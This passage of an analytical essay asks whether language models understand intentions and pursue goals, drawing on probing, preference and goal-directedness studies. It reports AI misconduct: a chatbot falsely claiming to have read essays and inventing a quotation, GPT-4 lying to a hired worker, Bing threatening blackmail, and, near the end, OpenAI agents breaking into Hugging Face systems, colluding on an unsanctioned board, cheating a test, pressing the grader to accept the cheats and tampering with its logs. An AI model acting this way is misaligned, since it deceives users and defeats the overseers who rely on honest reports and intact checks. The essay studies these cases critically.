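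Tiehen says that if models regularly lied or made threats to achieve their goals, that would be far better evidence than any test score. He considers two apparent examples from 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it did not act on the threat and had no obvious aim. GPT-4 reportedly told a worker hired online that it had a vision impairment, to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs out. Tiehen agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that GPT-4 did less of this by itself than the press suggested.

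This argument conflates the two conditions for conversation. Someone who understands other people but wants nothing from them has no reason to threaten them. A court interpreter uses her understanding of both parties in every sentence but tries not to influence either. A chatbot that lacked goals, or that had learned from preference training not to manipulate people, would behave as Tiehen describes no matter how well it understood them.

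The Turing test provides some of the evidence Tiehen asked for. The models had the goal of making people believe something false, and they succeeded in several hundred conversations. In UC San Diego's account, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Tiehen could fairly reply that playing a character doesn't require thinking about the interrogator, and the models' weaker results without the persona support that reply.

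How a model responds to everyday requests for help might be a better test of theory of mind. If it understands what people want, it should reply differently to two people who say the same thing for different reasons.

### Decoding what a sender wants

Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, tested this on smaller models whose internal workings can be inspected, in *They Infer What You Meant*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Kwon compared people who share their work for *recognition* with people who share it for *evaluation*.

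Both versions of each message had the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differed only in what came before it. In one version, the sender said he didn't usually share what he made but was proud of this one. In the other, he asked the model to be blunt because he would rather hear about the flaws before he published. Kwon used sixty objects and expressed each wish in eight ways.

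As a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which the later layers work. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. If the total is above zero, the probe labels the message "evaluation"; otherwise, it labels it "recognition". If the hidden state had only two numbers, each message would be a point on a graph, and the probe would draw a straight line between the two groups.

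The main risk is that the probe only detects particular words, such as "blunt". Kwon therefore trained it on seven of the eight pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right on the new wordings, which is no better than guessing. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B model, the probe got 74% right at an early layer and 100% at a later one. It also reached 100% in the five other models, from several developers.

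In a harder version, the sender never says what he wants. He mentions either that the object is a birthday present for his mother, which suggests he wants appreciation, or that it is going in his portfolio, which suggests he wants criticism. The probes got between 87% and 95% right. This evidence is weaker, because a classifier that counted words got 65%, and birthdays are a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, to separate warmth from intention, accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%.

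Associations between words for mental states can't easily explain these results on their own, since a message about a present for someone's mother doesn't mention the wish for appreciation. But the results don't show that a model has a causal theory of what people want, because it might only have learned which kinds of message tend to receive congratulations. In two of the models, the probe did almost as well before the developers trained them as assistants. At that stage a model has only learned to predict text, and a feature that distinguishes messages people praise from messages people criticise would help it do that.

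### What decoding can't prove

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Kwon also changed the hidden states to see whether the replies would change. This technique, called *steering*, adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the hidden state while the model writes.

Kwon first measured how often each model replied without unsolicited feedback when the sender wanted recognition. Kwon then steered the models towards "recognition".

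| Model | Normal replies | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often offered feedback to people who wanted recognition, although the probe could identify this desire from the models' hidden states. Kwon concludes that models often represent an intention without acting on it. The other three models usually acted on the intention.

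Unlike a probe alone, steering shows that the added pattern can affect what the model writes. But the pattern might just suppress criticism. When Kwon applied the same steering to replies to people who had asked for blunt comments, the share containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. In Llama it fell only from 68% to 42%.

Kwon replies that the steering makes the model treat the sender as wanting recognition, which would also explain the drop. Kwon also notes that the pattern for the sender's wish was largely distinct from a pattern based on whether the model's own replies offered feedback. This gives Kwon's reading some support, but Kwon admits that the second pattern was a rough estimate and that the two may be related. When the contrast was between people who wanted support and people who wanted help with a problem, steering worked no better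 than adding random patterns.

Even if Kwon is right about all this, the sender's wish is not quite what Grice meant by speaker meaning. Kwon calls it "the Gricean what-was-meant", but a man who shows someone a birdhouse hoping for praise may not *mean* that he wants praise, and he might be embarrassed if anyone recognised his wish. It is more like the broker's hope that the client will sell. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models identify people's goals than that they recognise communicative intentions.

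The scoring also counts some sensible replies as failures. The messages announce a birdhouse or a short story but don't include a picture or any text. One of Kwon's examples of failure is a reply that the model would love to read the story and provide feedback "if you're willing to share", which is reasonable when there is no story to read. Kwon and two independent raters largely agreed about which replies offered feedback, but this doesn't show that offering it was a mistake.

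All six models are small and came out in 2024 or earlier. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, avoided unwanted feedback in 78% of its replies. Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of the most capable commercial models, so Kwon's expectation that they also represent intentions this way remains a guess.

### Asking instead of guessing

When Kwon gave Qwen2.5-3B a general instruction to consider what the sender was looking for, the share of its replies that avoided unwanted feedback fell from 65% to 45%. Kwon thinks the model treated the instruction as permission to help. An explicit instruction about the sender's wishes raised the share to 93%. The model could do what the sender wanted once it was told what that was, just as GPT-4.5 could seem human once it was given a description of a suitable person.

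A human friend in the same position might say, "Lovely! Do you want comments, or are you just showing me?" Clarifying questions like this, a form of grounding, can make up for many poor guesses about what a speaker wants. Kwon's experiment gave no credit for them because each exchange ended after one reply. Landgrebe and Smith point out that nobody can directly see how a hearer has interpreted a remark. A misunderstanding may show only several turns later, when the speaker has to go back and correct it, or it may never be noticed.

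Counting a model's questions would not be enough to measure whether it interprets intentions. In the Turing test, one interrogator picked out a witness as a machine because it "always asks question back", and verdicts based on how witnesses handled questions were among the most accurate. People ask when they need to know something. Similarly, the railway clerk program asked "The train to Windsor?" only when the passenger's words fitted two different plans.

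A useful experiment would therefore mix messages that have a clear purpose with messages that don't, and test whether a model asks only about the unclear ones. It would also test whether the model remembers the answer. If the man with the birdhouse says he only wanted to show it to someone, a partner who understood him would not offer tips when he mentions his new bird table ten messages later. Kwon's results give some reason to doubt that small models would manage this, because even under steering, Qwen2.5-3B tended to drift back to offering feedback in longer replies.

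## Evidence on whether language models pursue goals

Researchers can test whether a language model pursues goals, even in the weak sense that a thermostat does, by changing its circumstances and checking whether it still works towards the same outcome. A model that fails this test may still have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. They measure goal-directedness (GD) as

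GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than acting at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so a careful builder would average several. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as accurately during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. The model's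 score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling another model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

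All eight models are now old, but the results show that a model can pursue a goal without using all its capabilities. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait of a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports more mixed results for one agent, which coped with changes that left its task equally hard but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

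In the tower experiments, the goal always came from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may also have goals from training, such as keeping its output short, which could conflict with careful measurement.

### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

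Coherent preferences don't form cycles. A model that prefers a parrot to a kayak, and a kayak to a bicycle, shouldn't prefer a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

The researchers also tried to summarise each model's choices with a set of scores. They assumed that an outcome's score varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

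P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If the parrot averages 2 and the kayak 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model picks the parrot about 84% of the time. Scores of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

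Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But a model can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them, just as a critic can rank five hundred films without trying to get another one made. A preference is a goal only if the model acts on it to bring the outcome about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models produce better work when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. They then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a thousand people from a terminal illness, if its work won. Other language models, which were not told the outcome at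 stake, compared pairs of entries.

| What the prompts compared | Share of comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well, or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

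The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but not when better writing would obtain an outcome they had said they preferred. They may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, although it made some difference, because they wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such harmful outcomes, so the drop in quality could be a trained reaction to harmful requests. Either way, the stated preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured did not act as goals in these tasks.

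### Choosing a task and having to do it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and made the choice matter by requiring them to start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model might choose between alphabetizing 40 words or 80, or between writing 40 crossword clues or 80. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work, even when the creative work would have produced just as much text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

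The researchers suggest that training doesn't easily explain this, because developers want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it. They also found that models preferred technical jobs to jobs in real estate, again for no obvious reason. However, they had no access to versions of the models from before preference training, so they couldn't rule out that these preferences came from predicting human text, which includes a great deal of writing about how dull it is to sort things.

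Economists use this method with people because people care about what they will have to do. Whether a model cares is part of the dispute, so making it do the work doesn't guarantee that its choice reveals a goal. It does show that the preference affects what the model goes on to produce. A model that chose the longer list but then looked for ways to avoid sorting it would be better evidence of a goal.

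### Preferences that change with the question

A goal should also stay the same when the wording changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell warn that survey results on models' cultural values may reflect the survey's design. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster found that models mostly ranked options in the same order, but that the strength of a preference could shift when an option moved to a different place in the list or when they added a third option clearly worse than one already there.

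A model's choices depend on the setting in which it is supposed to be working. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five settings. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across settings, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Changing the setting had a much greater effect than paraphrasing the question or reordering the options.

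*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that this kind of inconsistency is not random noise around a single set of preferences, because it follows patterns and remains even when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. The paper finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A person can have several rankings too, and may choose differently as a parent than as an employee. But if a model has no single ranking, it is harder to say which preferences are its own.

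### Whether the goals belong to a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot plays a character, and that its goals are the character's. Training text is full of people and fictional characters who want things, so a model that continues such text convincingly will depict someone who wants things.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different one that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. Perhaps a chatbot that says it wants to cheer the user up hasn't settled on a goal either, and is only producing what somebody with that goal would say.

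This would explain why models wrote better when the prompt called them "world-class", and why the setting affects their preferences so much. It differs from Mallory's make-believe, which the user engages in, because here the model's own output depicts the character whether or not the user plays along.

But a model can play a character and still pursue a goal. An undercover police officer who plays a drug buyer really arranges to meet the dealer, and changes her plans if he is late. A model that plays a determined salesman may likewise try one argument after another until the customer agrees, and it then pursues a goal for as long as it plays the role. The officer also has goals of her own behind the role, such as making an arrest, whereas on the role-play view the model may have none.

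In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read the preferences of a model's usual assistant character from the model's internal states. The probe could also predict some preferences of other characters that they told the model to play, so the characters seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating tasks. This could reflect an attitude of the system itself that persists across roles, or it could be a general mechanism for working out what any character would like, much as a novelist can imagine her characters' wishes without sharing them.

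### What Amanda Guinzburg's chatbot wanted

Sycophancy is a good test case for whether chatbots have independent goals, meaning goals that can conflict with the user's. A chatbot that agrees with everything may have no goals of its own. It may also resemble a person who agrees because they want above all to be liked, a goal that can conflict with the user's wish for honest advice.

In June 2025, Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. It offered to pick the strongest, and when she asked how it would know, it replied "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link, and it called the essay "stunning". Later she asked whether it was really reading her work, because it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It said it had read "every word" and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written.

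When she pointed this out, it promised her an honest explanation, but the explanation was also wrong. Stone and Stojnić report that it blamed the website hosting some of her essays and implied that it had read the others, though it hadn't.

One interpretation is that ChatGPT had no goal. Every reply, including the apology, was what a helpful editor might plausibly say at that point. An assistant that wanted to help would have noticed that it didn't have the text and asked her to paste it in. One that wanted to please her might have done the same, since she was bound to find out that a quotation was invented.

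The other interpretation is that it had a goal of pleasing her but pursued it badly. People who flatter often get caught too. Research that Stone and Stojnić cite found that chatbots give more favourable feedback on things the user is invested in, and often abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. Their replies therefore depend on what each user seems to want to hear, as they would if pleasing the user were a goal.

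We can't tell from a single transcript which of these interpretations is right, but we could test them with an experiment. Suppose a writer says that praise makes her suspicious and that she will trust only a reader who finds faults. A chatbot with a habit of praising would still praise her, while one with the goal of pleasing her would find faults, even in a perfect essay if pleasing her were its only goal. Kwon's experiment included a simple version of the first step. Small models usually criticised when people asked them to, so their behaviour was more flexible than a habit of praising everyone.

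Wang and colleagues found a less obvious form of sycophancy. When models could choose which of two questions to answer, they avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If the questions were otherwise alike, models chose the uncomfortable one only about one time in seven. A model with only a tendency to please could have chosen that question and given a flattering answer. Avoiding it makes more sense if the model has learned both to be honest and not to disappoint people, since the two tendencies conflict on such questions.

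If chatbots do pursue the goal of pleasing the user, that goal is independent of the user's own goals. Guinzburg wanted to know which essays were best, and pleasing her got in the way. The evidence that chatbots pursue this goal is suggestive but incomplete, since nobody has shown that the ones in these studies would change their methods over many turns to keep a user happy.

### Taking the initiative

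A conversation partner with goals should sometimes raise a topic, stick to a disagreement or leave. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hong, Levine and Dragan, which found that language models in dialogue didn't pursue goals of their own or steer the exchange towards a result over several turns. Models also failed to ask clarifying questions. This evidence is old, but it describes something different from ability, since a chatbot can be excellent at answering questions and still leave the user to direct the whole conversation.

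Wang and colleagues told their 20 models that they had some free time and could write about anything. Each wrote 20 essays. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models rarely wrote the kind of instructive text that users usually ask for. They differed more when they could also search the web and run programs. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns.

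So models do have favourite subjects, and they preferred questions about these subjects to nearly all the questions that real people had asked. But they chose these subjects when invited to write about anything, which doesn't show that they have a goal. A man who brings every conversation round to trains has a goal as well as a favourite topic. The study didn't test whether language models do this with their own favourite subjects.

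Disagreement is harder to interpret, because developers can train a model to yield or to stand firm. Piwek's chatbot, which gave up a correct answer when challenged, had no aim that could persist through an objection. A chatbot that defends the answer may be trying to convince the user of the truth, or may only have learned that correct answers don't change. The difference would show in how it argued. If it were trying to convince a user who didn't follow long multiplication, it would look for another way to explain.

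In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end a chat if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic meant this as a last resort, after the model had tried to redirect the conversation. It introduced the feature partly as a precaution in case the welfare of models matters. It said that in tests before release, Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

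Ending a chat that the user wants to continue is a clear case of acting against the partner's goal, which a recorded timetable or a railway enquiry program can't do. But Anthropic decided whether and when its models could leave, so the example is evidence of a goal independent of the user's, not of one the models set themselves. People leave conversations for many other reasons, such as boredom or needing to catch a bus, but Anthropic did not permit its models to leave just because a user was boring.

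### Goals that nobody intended

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go further in *How to Count AIs* (2026), claiming that AI agents already have their own goals, which differ from those of their makers and users. They argue that an agent pursues a task as it understands it and invents smaller goals along the way, and that its ultimate aims come from a mix of training, instructions, prompts and memories that no person fully controls. The three also supervised the study by Wang and colleagues.

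An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence than essays about memory. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

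In a summary of the report, Greenblatt describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the program that marked their work to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

By any ordinary standard, the agents were pursuing a goal, since they kept working towards one outcome for days and changed their methods when something failed. They behaved very differently from the models that made too little effort to measure a block twice. The break-in was real even if the agents are described as playing the role of determined cheats, and that description wouldn't help anyone predict when they would stop.

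OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to cheat, but developers can give an agent a goal without intending to. Suppose a father gives his daughter a sweet whenever she tidies her toys, and she starts tipping them out so that she can tidy them again. He didn't intend this, but his rewards produced it. Developers who reward agents for passing tests may likewise produce agents that try to pass by any means. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, adds that a system trained with rewards may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training, rather than the reward itself.

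METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question is whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Neither answer would show that the agents had adopted the goal for themselves. If investigators traced the cheating to such a run, it would be an accidental product of training, much like a chatbot's flattery, and if they couldn't, its source would still be unknown.

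Evidence for that would have to show how the agents treated the goal, for example whether they weighed cheating against other aims and could give it up for a reason. The daughter's goal might become her own in this sense if she realised why her father gave her sweets and decided to carry on anyway. Ward calls the ability to reflect on one's aims and change them *self-reflection*. He knew of no tests of it in AI systems, and thought it unclear whether any current system could do it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, but a model can prefer to keep its values without having examined them.

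The incident is also little evidence of what chatbots pursue in conversation. The agents had a program marking their work, tools to attack it with, and days to keep trying. Someone who asks a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend doesn't mark the reply and may leave after reading it. A model might pursue a score relentlessly in the first situation and nothing in particular in the second.

The messages on the board are closer to conversation than the break-in is. If one agent misunderstood a request, and the agent that made it noticed and explained what it had meant, that would be evidence of agents responding to each other's meaning while pursuing a goal. But agents working on the same test have little reason to want different things, so their cooperation couldn't show how a model deals with a person whose goals conflict with its own.
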